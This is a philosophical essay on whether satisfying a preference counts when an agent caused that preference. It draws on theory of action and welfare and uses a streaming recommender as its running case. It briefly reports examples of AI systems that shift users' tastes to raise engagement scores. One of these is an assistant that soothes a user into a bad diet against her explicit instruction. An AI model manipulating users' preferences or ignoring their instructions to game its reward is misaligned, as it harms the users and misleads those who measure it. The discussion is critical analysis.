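# Right outcome by the wrong causal route in preference satisfaction

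## What it means to satisfy a preference, and how the cause can go wrong

A person's preference is satisfied when the state of affairs she prefers comes about. Economists, some philosophers of welfare and many builders of AI systems use preference satisfaction to measure how well things are going for someone, or how well a product or policy serves her. This measure is incomplete because it only compares what she wants with what she gets, and someone else can make the two agree by changing either. If they change what she wants, she may get exactly what she prefers and still have reason to complain about how it came about. Philosophers have discussed this problem in the theory of action, the theory of welfare and debates about which of a person's desires are really her own. AI researchers encountered it later, because systems that learn what people like can also change what they like.

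Suppose a viewer of a streaming site prefers documentaries. The site's recommender, the software that chooses what each visitor sees, has few documentaries to offer and is poor at predicting which ones she will enjoy, but it has plenty of short clips. The company judges the recommender by the share of viewers who get what they want. The recommender can raise that share by improving its documentaries, with a better catalogue and better predictions. It can also lead the viewer to prefer clips, by placing a few beside each documentary, then a few more, until she comes to the site for clips. Both routes raise the share, and in both the viewer ends up getting what she wants. Most people will feel that the second route is suspect, but it is hard to say why.

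This can happen without anyone at the company planning it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a score for each result) are usually scored on clicks and other signs of engagement. Each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment, so training can exploit her tastes like any other part of the environment. A change in her tastes that loses clicks at first can bring in enough clicks later to make up for the loss.

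### Preferences, and two ways to match them

The viewer is the subject, the person whose preference is in question. The recommender is the agent, meaning whoever or whatever acts on the outcome or the preference, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software.

A preference is a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Psychologists similarly distinguish preference from desire, which has a single object. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report that people judge the same object differently when they rate it alone and when they compare it with an alternative. So the viewer may like clips and still prefer documentaries. A recommender that makes her fonder of clips has not changed her preference until she ranks clips above documentaries.

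Rankings are hard to observe. Economists often infer them from choices ("revealed" preferences), while survey researchers ask people outright ("stated" preferences). People misreport what they want, and their answers can depend on how the question is worded. Choices depend on what was on offer, so a click on a clip is poor evidence that someone prefers clips to documentaries if the page had nothing else worth clicking. More fundamentally, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018, as Franklin and colleagues recount, that nobody can recover both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from her behaviour without making normative assumptions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the same behaviour even fits the absurd hypothesis that she is doing her best to frustrate her own preferences.

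The viewer's habits may have changed while her preference has not, and the company's figure may have risen because the company counts clicks as preferences. That would be a measurement error. The case is harder if she really has come to prefer clips and would sincerely say so.

An agent serves a preference when it changes the world to fit a preference that the subject has independently of the agent's plan. It shapes a preference when it changes what the subject prefers, intentionally or not. The viewer's new taste for clips is an induced preference because she has it as a result of what the recommender did. Shaping is not wrong by definition, since teachers and friends also shape preferences. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation, and leave the boundaries to further research.

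### Why the end of wanting is not satisfaction

One could try to avoid the problem by saying that satisfying people just means ending their wanting. The two routes would then count equally as satisfaction, since both leave the viewer content and no longer looking for anything. Bertrand Russell defended a similar theory of desire in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921).

Russell defined desire by behaviour, rejecting as "radically mistaken" the common-sense view that a desire is an attitude towards something imagined. He began with animals, whose desires we can only infer from what they do. A hungry animal is restless, searches for food, eats, and perhaps lies down to sleep. Russell called such a sequence a behaviour-cycle, meaning a series of movements that tend to cause a certain result and continue until they have caused it, unless death, an accident or a new behaviour-cycle interrupts them. The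 "purpose" of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally with a period of quiet, and the animal "desires" that result for as long as the cycle lasts. He believed the same definitions apply to humans, in whom discomfort starts the cycle. He found support in psychoanalysis, whose patients claimed to want one thing while their actions tended towards another. On this account, people can be quite wrong about what they want, because only experience can show them what stops the discomfort.

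Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if someone wants to eat an apple and a punch in the stomach takes away his appetite, Russell's theory of desire implies that he wanted the punch all along. *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire* (Griffin, 2015) traces the objection to Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Remarks* and considers what Russell could have replied. Russell could not easily reply that the punch was an accident that interrupted the cycle of behaviour without completing it, because he defined an accident as the intervention of purely physical laws, and those laws are at work in everything anybody does. When a bottle slips from a man's hand and smashes, we call it an accident because we already know that he wanted a drink. Someone who saw only his movements could just as well conclude that he wanted to drop the bottle.

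Russell might instead have relied on the word "tend", since the search for an apple does not usually end in a punch. Griffin answers that we cannot count how such searches usually end until we have identified which behaviour is a search for an apple, which requires knowing what the person wants. Counting tendencies also gives silly results for the incompetent, since it implies that a police force that seldom catches anyone wants criminals to escape. His best example is a woman who goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none, and eats an apple. Until the last moment, her behaviour is just what it would have been had she wanted an apple from the start. The same can be true of a viewer who opens a page of recommendations to find a documentary and ends up watching clips.

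In *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* (2020), Peter Baumann distinguishes three things that Russell conflated. A desire can cease, as when someone gives up on having spaghetti tonight. It can lead to a feeling of contentment, which Baumann calls satisfaction. And its content can come true, which he calls fulfilment and which the rest of this discussion calls "satisfaction". The last two often go together, but a person may get the ham sandwich she wanted and remain hungry, or get a cheese sandwich and be happier than the ham would have made her. Baumann thinks a Russellian can fix the confusion between ceasing and contentment by requiring that the relief come from the person's own behaviour, caused by her discomfort. Relief from a drug slipped into her coffee would then not count. He sees no way to fix the confusion involving fulfilment, because what would fulfil a desire depends on what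 it is a desire for, and that is settled before anything ends the desire.

The viewer no longer prefers documentaries, and the recommender did not satisfy that preference, however content she is. In this respect the clips are like the punch, but they also left her with a new preference, which the recommender does satisfy in the full sense that what she now prefers comes about. Wittgenstein's objection therefore rules out the claim that she got what she originally wanted, but not the claim that she gets what she wants now, which is all the company's figure records.

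People ordinarily learn what pleases them by trying it, and Baumann observes that they often come to want a thing because they have learned that it would please them. So it is also not enough to object that the new preference arose from experience of clips. A defender of the recommender could say that it only let the viewer find out what she likes. But one can reply with a part of Russell's theory that withstands the punch example. In *The Analysis of Mind* he describes how believing that one wants something can produce a real desire for it. A jilted man, too vain to admit that he wants revenge, concludes that he wants to travel round the world. He comes to want this and goes, but finds the East disappointing. Russell called this a secondary desire. It is genuine and can move the man to act, but fulfilling it cannot thoroughly satisfy him while the first desire goes unmet. Whether the viewer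 has discovered a taste or acquired a secondary desire depends on how her preference arose, and a record of how happily she clicks this month may be too short to show which.

Russell had earlier used an example that illustrates a different problem. In 1913, arguing against William James's account of knowledge, he imagined setting off for the next street to look for his dog, accidentally falling into a coal-cellar, and finding that the dog had fallen in too. Griffin wonders why Russell, having thought of this case, did not foresee the trouble for his own theory. In this example, Russell's wish to be with his dog neither fades nor gives way to another wish. He gets what he wants, but the wish leads to that outcome by the wrong causal route.

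### Three questions about one case

Suppose the viewer now prefers clips and gets them. People who disagree about whether that is all right may be answering different questions: whether she gets what she prefers, whether getting it is good for her, and whether the recommender has done what it was supposed to do.

An example from Carroll and colleagues shows how the answers can differ. Alice has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. However, the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries scores better than urging her to eat vegetables, so it soothes her and supports her bad diet. In the end she is truly content and endorses what it did. Alice gets what she now prefers, but it is doubtful that this is good for her. The assistant went against her plain instruction but did what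 its training rewarded, so the answer to the third question also depends on whose expectations are meant.

If the assistant refuses when she asks for fast food, she does not get what she prefers at that moment, but her health probably benefits and the assistant has followed her original instruction. Luck can also make the answers to these questions differ. If a broadcaster opens its archive to everyone and the viewer's evenings fill with excellent documentaries, she gets what she prefers and benefits from it, although the recommender has done nothing.

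A common definition in AI research treats the third question as part of the first: a system is aligned with a person if it acts to satisfy her preferences as far as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this definition becomes unclear once her preferences change or conflict across contexts, because it does not specify which ones the system should act on. They would hold a system to standards that fit its role, and a general-purpose assistant to the ideal of a good assistant. A recommender that cultivates a taste because the taste is cheap to supply could fail such a standard even if the viewer is delighted. The drawback is that somebody must work out what a good assistant does, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the matter to negotiate.

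The second question is also hard to answer. Many writers identify a person's interest with her idealised preferences, those she would have with full information, time to reflect and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues reply that the choice of these conditions is itself a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Some people feel that their truest wants emerge in the heat of the moment. If we tell the viewer that she ought to have documentaries because she would choose them on cool reflection, we assume that she wants to be guided by cool reflection.

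### The two causal links

Two causal links matter in all these cases, one from the preference to the outcome and one from the agent to the preference. A causal graph helps keep them apart. It is a diagram with a name for each thing that can vary and an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another, so a missing arrow means there is no direct effect. In the viewer's case, the things that can vary are the recommender's policy, her preference, and what she gets to watch. An arrow runs from preference to viewing because the recommender detects her tastes and responds to them. Another runs from policy to viewing because the policy determines what is on the page. The suspect arrow runs from policy to preference.

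Franklin and colleagues draw a more general diagram, in which a person's preferences depend on her capabilities, her surroundings when she chooses, and her past behaviour. Preferences also affect behaviour, so the two form a loop. For example, what she likes affects what she watches, which in turn affects what she comes to like. Using separate variables for each day removes the loop from the diagram, because today's viewing then affects tomorrow's preferences.

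Observation alone will rarely show which arrows are real. If people who watch many clips also prefer clips, either the watching or the preference may have caused the other. It helps to intervene, which means setting a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. The company could randomly assign viewers to a page with many clips or one with few, and some months later offer both groups the same full choice. If their preferences then differ by more than chance would explain, the arrow from policy to preference is real.

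We can test the other link, from the viewer's preference to what she watches, only in thought. We imagine that the recommender's policy stays fixed but her preference is set back to documentaries. If she would still be shown clips, her preference has no influence on what she gets, and she has come to want what was going to happen anyway. If she would be shown documentaries again, the recommender does respond to her preference, even though it also changed that preference. Both links can be present at once, which is one reason we can learn so little about a system from knowing that it gives people what they want.

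Saying that the recommender changed her preference also requires a baseline, which is what her preferences would have been if the recommender had followed a stated default. The default might be to recommend at random, to list everything by date, or to continue as it did last year. Her friends might have won her over to clips anyway, in which case the recommender made little difference in the end. If the default is no recommender at all, even the honest route may count as shaping, since better documentaries can deepen a taste for documentaries. No one can observe the baseline for a single viewer, who lives through only one history, but a comparison group gives an estimate for many viewers together.

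A graph with a baseline does not settle the moral question. Carroll and colleagues describe a toy model in which a system can either leave a user alone or influence him. They note that the influence looks sinister under one story about the model and welcome under another, even though the mathematics is the same.

A case therefore has to be judged in stages. The first stage is to describe whose preference it is, what it is for, when it is held, and what happened. The second is to examine the link from the preference to the outcome, where the danger is what philosophers of action call a deviant causal chain, in which a mental state causes the result it aims at, but not in the way that intentional action requires. The third is to examine the link from the agent to the preference, which means asking whether satisfaction counts when someone created the preference in order to satisfy it, and what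 makes a preference the subject's own. Measuring the two routes is of little use until someone has decided which influences count against the agent. An objective for training an AI system depends on that decision, and a test of the finished system depends on some view of what the objective should have rewarded.

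## Did the outcome come about because of the preference?

In Russell's coal-cellar example, a man's search for his dog succeeds by accident. Philosophers of action have collected such cases since the 1960s because they are counterexamples to an attractive definition of acting intentionally. In discussing these cases, they have worked out in detail what it takes for something to happen because of a state of mind.

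According to the definition, a person does something intentionally when her beliefs and desires both make sense of it and cause it. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* shows why the definition mentions causes. Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and also a bottle of cream soda, which he believes he can get there. Either wish would make sense of the trip. If he went only for the haircut, that seems to be because only the wish for a haircut caused the trip.

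A wish can also cause its own fulfillment in ways that have nothing to do with acting on it. Roderick Chisholm imagined a nephew who plans to kill his uncle. The plan agitates him so much that he drives badly and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. *Freedom to Act* (Davidson 1973) describes a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of the man on his rope. The climber knows that loosening his hold would do it, and this unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. In another case from the essay, which Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. All three men get what they wanted partly because they wanted it, but none of them brings it about intentionally.

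### Where the chain goes astray

The climber's nervousness makes him loosen his grip before he has decided anything, so the deviation occurs between his mental state and his movement. Myles Brand called this antecedential deviance. The gunman moves exactly as he intended, but an accident occurs between his movement and its result, which Brand called consequential deviance. Other writers use the terms basic and non-basic deviance, or primary and secondary deviance, and divide the cases slightly differently.

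Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, explains why the place matters. The gunman intentionally pulled the trigger and shot at his enemy, whereas the climber did nothing intentionally, however we describe it. Keil groups the nephew with the gunman because the nephew is intentionally driving. But the nephew's case contains both faults. His plan affects the car only through his agitation, much as the climber's wish affects the rope only through his nerves, and the man in the road is his uncle only by coincidence.

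### Plans

One proposed solution is to require that the outcome come about according to plan. Jerome Shaffer suggested this for the nephew's case, arguing that a person intentionally brings about an end that needs means only if she also intentionally brings about the means. The nephew did not intentionally run anyone over. David Armstrong's version deals with the gunman, whose plan did not include the pigs. He reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun, that the bullet would enter his enemy's body, and that the enemy would die.

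The climber is harder to exclude. Keil, following Ralf Stoecker, notes that the climber had no expectations about what would cause his grip to loosen, so he had no false ones. We could require that his belief and wish first make him want to loosen his hold. Davidson saw that this only replaces one problem with two, because we must then explain how the belief and wish produced the new want, and how the new want loosened his hold.

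Even for the gunman, the requirement must allow some deviation, because hardly anything happens exactly as planned. A footballer whose shot goes in off the goalkeeper's fingertips has still scored intentionally. Christoph Lumer proposed asking whether the person would have acted differently if he had known about the complication in advance. The footballer would have taken the same shot, so his goal counts. Keil adopts this criterion, but it may be too lenient in the gunman's case. If the gunman cares only about the death, he might gladly fire the wild shot knowing that it will set off the pigs.

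The opposite approach is to put more detail into the plan. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) imagines someone asking the gunman afterwards whether he meant the pigs to kill her. He answers that he meant the bullet to hit her. But if the bullet had hit her protective vest and knocked her onto a knife, he would not have meant that either. Each answer adds a detail to the plan, but we can then imagine another accident that fits the new plan, and eventually the plan becomes too elaborate for anyone to have had in mind. Di Nucci also objects that adding details changes the example, because the original gunman intended to kill his victim, which can be done in many ways.

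### Sensitivity and control

Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop tried to solve the problem by requiring that, when someone acts intentionally, a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies a related idea to the climber, whose hand would not have opened differently if the rope had been stickier. The climber also fails Peacocke and Bishop's requirement, because his nerves would have opened his hand just as suddenly if he had intended to let the rope out slowly. The nephew fails it too. If he had planned only to frighten his uncle, the same agitation could have sent the car into the same man. The gunman's finger did respond to his intention, so in his case the requirement must extend to the result. The pigs would have trampled the victim even if the gunman had meant only to wound him.

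Peacocke himself supplied the standard counterexample, quoted in Buckareff's *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025). A neurophysiologist reads a person's intentions from her brain and decides on a particular occasion to produce exactly the motor impulses that will carry them out. Her arm moves just as she intends, and it would have moved differently if she had intended something else. But the neurophysiologist decides whether it moves at all. Bishop called such causal chains "heteromesial", meaning that they pass through a second person's intentional actions.

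In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd approaches deviance by first defining control. He imagines Frankie, a hopeless batter who has never hit a home run. Frankie shuts his eyes, intends to hit one, swings, and does. The result matches his intention perfectly, but he had almost no control over it, because he would have missed if the ball had come in an inch higher or his arms had been a little more tired. Shepherd therefore measures control by how often a person succeeds when the intention stays fixed and the circumstances vary over a large, well-chosen range. If a darts player aims for the bullseye in 100 varied situations and hits it 11 times, his control is 0.11. If he lands within an inch of it 46 times, his control by that looser standard is 0.46.

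A success is then free of deviance if it is within the person's normal range across those circumstances and comes about by the causal pathways that normally produce her successes there. The nephew's agitation, the climber's nerves and the pigs in the gunman's case seldom bring about what a person intends, so these conditions exclude all three cases.

The difficulty lies in the word "normally" in Shepherd's definition. A climber might be so anxious that any thought of dropping his partner makes his hand open, whatever the conditions. Nerves would then be the normal pathway of his successes, and the definition seems to count the fall as controlled, although he never chooses to let go. Shepherd could reply that this range of circumstances is badly chosen, but it is hard to see how he could show that without assuming that nerves are the wrong pathway. His definition works well when deviance is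 rare but badly when it is reliable, as it will be with an agent that routinely shapes preferences.

### Guidance, or no cure

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that a movement counts as an action because the person guides it while it happens, not because of what comes before it. Guiding a movement does not require doing anything. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he still guides the car because he is ready and able to intervene.

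Di Nucci thinks that the idea of guidance should replace causal theories of action. The climber does not guide his hand, and nobody guides the pigs. Di Nucci supports the proposal with the case of a gunman named Ian. Ian's bullet follows the planned path exactly, but only because an invisible superhero takes control of it halfway and steers it. Ian does not kill intentionally, even though everything goes according to plan. If the superhero stands by and Ian's shot needs no help, Di Nucci is willing to say that both of them have guidance.

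But guidance is hard to extend to results. A marksman who shoots straight cannot correct the bullet's path after he fires either, yet he kills intentionally. Keil makes this point against a similar proposal by John Searle. Defenders of guidance can reply that when the marksman aimed, he controlled where the bullet would go. They then need to explain how a person can control events he can no longer influence, and Shepherd's success rates look like the obvious way to do that.

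Davidson concluded that the problem could not be fully solved. He was unsure whether anyone could deal with accidents outside the body, such as the pigs, but thought the climber's problem could not be overcome. In a later essay, *Intending*, he said only that attitudes must cause an action "in the right way", and called the result incomplete and unsatisfactory. A complete list of conditions would amount to a law specifying exactly when beliefs and desires lead to an intentional action, and he argued elsewhere that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical.

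Keil defends this pessimism but thinks we can still say what deviant chains deviate from. A plan has blanks, as a novel does. If Flaubert never mentions whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, there is no fact about it. Nothing in the gunman's plan excluded the pigs, because he had never thought of them. He can fill in the blank only afterwards, by saying that he did not mean to do it like that. Keil denies that this lets people say whatever suits them, because their answer must be the one they would have given beforehand if someone who knew the future had asked them about the complication.

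### What people make of a lucky shot

These arguments depend heavily on what seems intentional to philosophers. Sousa, Holbrook and Swiney (2015) presented such cases to 306 American adults, all unpaid online volunteers, in *Moral asymmetries in judgments of agency withstand ludicrous causal deviance*. Each volunteer read one of ten stories, with about thirty readers per story. In half the stories, Sam wants to upset his neighbour by shooting a vase the neighbour inherited. In the others, Fred has to break a vase to win a game. Neither man is skilled with a rifle, and the shot goes off course, but the vase breaks anyway.

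The researchers varied how the vase breaks over five levels. At the first level, the bullet bounces off a rock into the vase. At the fifth, it hits the tyre of a passing car, which strikes a post, which breaks off a branch. The chain continues through a rolling log, a mousetrap and a startled squirrel to a small boy, who picks up the vase and throws it towards the squirrel. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame or credit the man deserved, whether it sounded right to say he broke the vase, and whether it sounded right to say he broke it intentionally.

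All three ratings fell as the chain grew longer, and ratings of blame and credit fell least. Sam received higher ratings than Fred on all three questions at each of the first four levels. At the fifth level, Sam still received more blame than Fred received credit, but the other two differences were no longer statistically significant. Sousa and colleagues conclude that the gap in judged intentionality persists at all but the most extreme level. The gap may persist there too, since its 95% confidence interval at the fifth level ran from about 2.1 points higher for Sam to 0.4 points higher for Fred, and the effect of longer chains across the whole experiment did not differ significantly between the two men.

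Sousa and colleagues explain the gap by proposing that people have two concepts of intentional action. One requires only that the result match the aim, while the other also requires that it come about by the planned means. The participants' own explanations fit this. Some wrote that the man had meant to break the vase and had succeeded, and others that he could not have intended all those random things. The researchers suggest that the aim stands out more when people are considering blame for wrongdoing, whereas many people look at the route when considering credit for an achievement. If so, the route should matter to how we judge a company that takes credit for giving people what they want.

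### Wishes that luck can satisfy

Unlike an intention, a preference can be satisfied by an outcome it did not cause. Gilbert Harman and John Searle held that an intention refers to its own causal role. If I intend to raise my arm, I intend that this very intention should raise it. If a neighbour grabs my wrist and lifts it, my arm goes up but my intention is unfulfilled. By contrast, a wish for sunshine tomorrow comes true if the sun shines, even though the wish had no effect on the weather.

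Most preferences, like the wish for sunshine, can be satisfied however the outcome comes about. A viewer who prefers documentaries would get what she prefers even if a clerk's mistake opened a broadcaster's archive to everyone. Keil describes a woman who sets out to die and uses several means at once to make sure of it. All of them fail, and she dies of pneumonia three days later. His answer to whether she achieved her aim is both yes and no. He doubts that she could have had an intention to die no matter how, since intentions of that kind would blur the difference between what we do and what merely happens to us. Preferences can be that broad, because many of the things we prefer merely happen to us.

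Some preferences specify how the outcome must come about. A runner may prefer winning fairly to losing, and losing to winning by a trick. If her brother bribes the other runners to slow down, she comes first, but her preference is unsatisfied rather than satisfied in a deviant way. Keil treats intentions in the same way. If the gunman had specifically intended to kill with a well-aimed shot to the head, the death caused by the pigs would not have fulfilled his intention.

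Few people list such conditions in advance, so we may have to ask what they would have said. Suppose Keil's imaginary questioner, who knows the future, tells the viewer before she first opens the streaming site that it has few documentaries and will gradually bring her to prefer clips. If she objects, she has a meta-preference that the recommender has gone against. But her objection doesn't show that her later preference for clips goes unsatisfied, because that preference may not include any condition on how it arose.

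An unusual route can therefore still satisfy a preference, unless the preference excludes that route. But the route does affect whether an agent has served the preference. Suppose a guest orders soup, and her order flusters a new waiter so much that he grabs the wrong tray, which happens to have soup on it. Her order caused the soup to arrive, and she has what she wanted. But the waiter has not carried out her order, for much the same reason that the climber did not drop his partner intentionally. He might have brought soup even if she had asked for salad.

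Serving a preference also differs from carrying out an intention in that, when one person serves another's preference, the causal chain always passes through somebody else. This is what makes Peacocke's neurophysiologist disturbing, but a guest has no complaint that her soup depends on the waiter's decisions. Buckareff draws a distinction that applies to both cases. Someone who has pledged to help another person achieve her goals, whatever his own may be, is like a reliable prosthesis and shares responsibility for the result, whereas someone who intervenes to guarantee an outcome he wants takes control away from her. According to Buckareff, the same is true if he leaves the work to a device, because the device carries out its designer's intentions by proxy. So a company could not excuse its recommender merely by pointing out that software has no intentions.

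### When nothing happens by accident

Now suppose the recommender flawlessly steers the viewer towards clips. Its operators have decided that she will watch clips. The software measures her reaction to the first few, adds more when she accepts them, and holds back when she seems about to leave. After some months she prefers clips and gets them.

None of the proposed cures rules out this sequence. It follows the operators' plan. It is sensitive to what they intend, since if they had chosen cookery programmes, she would now prefer those. It may work on 95 viewers out of 100, at any hour and on any device, which would be a high degree of control on Shepherd's measure. It also meets Frankfurt's condition, because the system is ready to correct her whenever she drifts back. It involves no accident like the loss of nerve or the pigs in the earlier examples. If a causal route could be wrong only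 by being accidental, we would have to count this one as right.

Better control by the agent would have helped the waiter, but it does not help here, since a clumsier recommender would have left more of the viewer's old taste intact. The fault is that the operators chose the outcome first and then adjusted the viewer's preference to fit it, as if the preference were a belief that needed correcting. Ordinarily, a belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a preference. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. If a shopper believes that the baker has rye bread and he has none, she should change her belief, but his lack of it gives her no such reason to change her preference for rye, although she may have to buy something else.

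The phrase "deviant causal chain" therefore fits the case poorly. The climber's wish does cause the result, though by an abnormal route. The viewer's preference for clips played no part in the operators' choice of clips, because she did not yet have it when they chose. The outcome they chose shaped their plan, which led to her preference.

This also undermines asking people afterwards. The gunman can say that he did not mean to do it like that, because his purposes are much the same after the shot as before it. But the viewer looks back with tastes that the route gave her, so she may sincerely say that clips are what she was always looking for. Keil's constraint would have us go by what she would have said beforehand, but he devised it for someone specifying a detail that an unchanged intention left open, and her preference has changed.

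### A test, and some cases against it

The discussion so far suggests that we can test whether an outcome tracks a preference by asking whether the agent would have produced a different outcome if the subject had preferred something else, independently of the agent's plan. We can imagine the viewer arriving at the site with a preference for concerts, or for cookery programmes, and the agent carrying on as it would have done. The outcome tracks her preference if she ends up with concerts in the first case and cookery in the second, but not if she ends up with clips every time.

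A recommender that changed a viewer's taste may still respond to whatever taste she has now, so a test that varied only her present preference would not detect the problem. To test whether the outcome depends on a preference she held independently of the recommender, we have to vary the taste she arrived with and trace each case through to the outcome.

Whether the preference brought about the outcome can be a matter of degree. Following Shepherd, we could imagine a hundred versions of the viewer who arrive with different tastes, and count how many end up with something that fits those original tastes. Like his measure, the count depends on the range of cases we choose. If all hundred arrive wanting some kind of documentary, even a system that offers only documentaries will score well.

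A seller who stocks only vanilla ice cream fails the test, since he would have handed over vanilla whatever the customer wanted. Yet he has not shaped her preference, and she gets what she wants if she happens to want vanilla. The broadcaster who opens an archive to everyone also fails. So failing the test shows that the preference did not determine the outcome, which can result from luck or limited options as well as from shaping. The test also can't be applied when the subject had no independent preference to vary, like a child who has never heard a violin.

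Passing the test is not quite enough either. A spiteful agent could find out what each customer independently prefers, supply the opposite, and then bring her to like it. It would give clips to customers who prefer documentaries and documentaries to those who prefer clips. The outcome would depend entirely on the independent preference, and every customer would end up with what she then prefers. We can exclude this agent by requiring that the outcome also fit the independent preference, both in the actual case and in the imagined ones.

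In a harder case, the agent does everything right. A cook asks his guest what she would like, and he cooks fish because she prefers it. He doesn't know that the lamb in his refrigerator has gone bad. If she had preferred lamb, he would have gone to fetch it, thrown it away and cooked the fish. She would have been served fish either way, so the cook fails the test. Yet he plainly served her preference, and spoiled lamb that he never looked at should not change our opinion of him.

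Davidson discussed the same structure in connection with freedom. A man may do something by choice that other forces would have made him do anyway. Davidson answered that it still depends on the man whether he does it intentionally. Similarly, although the guest would have eaten fish whatever she preferred, her preference settled whether the cook made it as the dish she had asked for or as a substitute with an apology.

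To use this answer, we would have to ask how the cook came to cook the fish and ignore what the bad lamb would have led to. This makes the test more accurate but less independent, because we would already have to know which features of the actual route matter. Whether the outcome would have changed under a different preference is still good evidence, and when a recommender delivers the same clips to every kind of viewer, there is no backup cause like the spoiled lamb to explain the result. As a definition, the revised test would require that the guest's preference led to the fish being served and did so "in the right way", a phrase Davidson never found a way to spell out.

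## Does satisfaction count when someone made the preference in order to satisfy it?

A recommender can give a viewer what she now wants and also be the reason she wants it, which raises the question of whether getting it is good for her. According to the desire theory of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This seems to imply that anyone could benefit her by giving her new wants and then satisfying them, but critics have devised cases in which that is hard to believe.

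### A drug and a red tree

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines making such an offer to someone who accepts a theory of this kind. Parfit will inject him with an addictive drug, and from then on he will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, but the desire becomes very painful if it goes unfulfilled for an hour. Parfit promises ample supplies of the drug, and the rest of each day will go on as before.

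Most people would refuse the offer, and would regret the addiction if Parfit went ahead anyway. But the regret could be mild, since the main inconvenience is having to carry the drug around. Suppose the wish not to be an addict has a strength of 5 and each morning's desire has a strength of 50. Without the drug, the man has one fulfilled wish, worth 5. With it, he loses 5 for the frustrated wish and gains 50 for one injection, which leaves him with 45. Theories that add up desires in this way, which Parfit calls Summative, imply that Parfit has done the addict a favour. Parfit thinks it more plausible that the addict gains nothing from having and fulfilling these desires, and concludes that we should not measure a life by such a sum.

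In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Christoph Fehige imagines that we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman, Kate, a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. He concludes that we have done Kate no good and might as well have left her and the tree alone. Parfit allows that fulfilling some desires improves a life, but Fehige holds that a satisfied preference is never better than no preference at all, other things being equal.

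Both cases have features that could mislead us. Kate's tree may be too remote from her life to matter to her welfare, whatever the origin of her wish. Parfit describes meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wanting him to recover, and never hearing of him again. If the stranger does recover, that is not good for Parfit, who therefore prefers a theory that counts only desires about one's own life. A fairer test would be to paint Kate's kitchen red and give her a pill that makes her want a red kitchen. If she then enjoys the colour every morning, Fehige's verdict is less obvious. In the drug case, people may be reacting to the word "addiction" and the threat of pain.

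What happens to a person's existing preferences also matters. Suppose a viewer prefers documentaries with a strength of 6, but her streaming site rarely has any. The recommender might replace this preference with one for clips, with a strength of 4, and always supply them. Or it might leave her wish for documentaries unchanged and unmet, and add a wish for clips on the bus, where she used to look out of the window. Or it might give her a taste for string quartets, which she had never heard and which the site has in abundance. The numbers are artificial, but they make it easier to see where theories of welfare disagree. A theory can count every satisfied preference, only frustrated preferences, only preferences about one's life as a whole, or only preferences that are one's own.

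### Counting every satisfied preference

Chris Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends a simple Summative theory that counts only basic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. Each desire adds its strength to a person's welfare when satisfied and subtracts it when frustrated. A desire is satisfied only if the person still has it while she is getting its object, a condition Heathwood calls concurrence. Someone who wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, when he no longer cares, has not satisfied a desire.

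One of Heathwood's examples is a sleepless man who watches infomercials until he wants nothing more than a Flowbee Vacuum Haircut System. Heathwood holds that an objectionable process is not enough to make the resulting desire defective, so if the man can afford the Flowbee, is glad to see it and stays glad, he is better off. Heathwood accepts that getting one often wouldn't benefit the man, but for other reasons. A desire that depends on clever marketing will probably be gone soon after the parcel arrives, and by the concurrence condition there is then no desire left to satisfy. Or the man may spend so much on it that he can't get other things he wants, which makes buying it bad for him on balance.

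Someone might object that the man doesn't "really" want the gadget. Heathwood replies that he can make sense of an inauthentic desire only as one that conflicts with many of the person's other desires. Satisfying it would frustrate those other desires, and the theory already counts that as bad for the person.

These replies work well against bad marketing. But a skilled recommender gives people tastes that last, cost them nothing extra and fit in with the rest of what they want, so the better it is at shaping tastes, the less Heathwood can object to on the viewer's behalf. He could still hold that the company wronged the viewer by doing something good for her, because he insists that we judge lives by dignity, virtue and achievement as well as welfare, and that a theory of welfare does not tell us what is morally permissible.

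Heathwood set Parfit's drug aside in 2005 but discusses it in a later essay, *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*. He doubts that the case is possible as Parfit describes it. The addict strongly wants the injection, knows when he is getting it and goes on wanting it while he gets it, yet is supposed to feel no pleasure. That conflicts with Parfit's view that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. If the drug does give pleasure, it resembles a harmless new food that a friend introduces us to and we come to crave daily, like morning coffee. The addict wishes he were not addicted, but Heathwood compares him to someone whose severe religious upbringing has left her with an aversion to innocent pleasures. If she cannot lose the aversion, she does best to enjoy the pleasures and put up with the aversion.

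This is a good reply to the drug case, but it does not extend to Kate, who need not experience anything when the tree turns red. Heathwood has no settled answer to cases like hers. In 2005 he admitted that the theory he was defending was probably false, because it counts desires for things as remote as the stranger's recovery.

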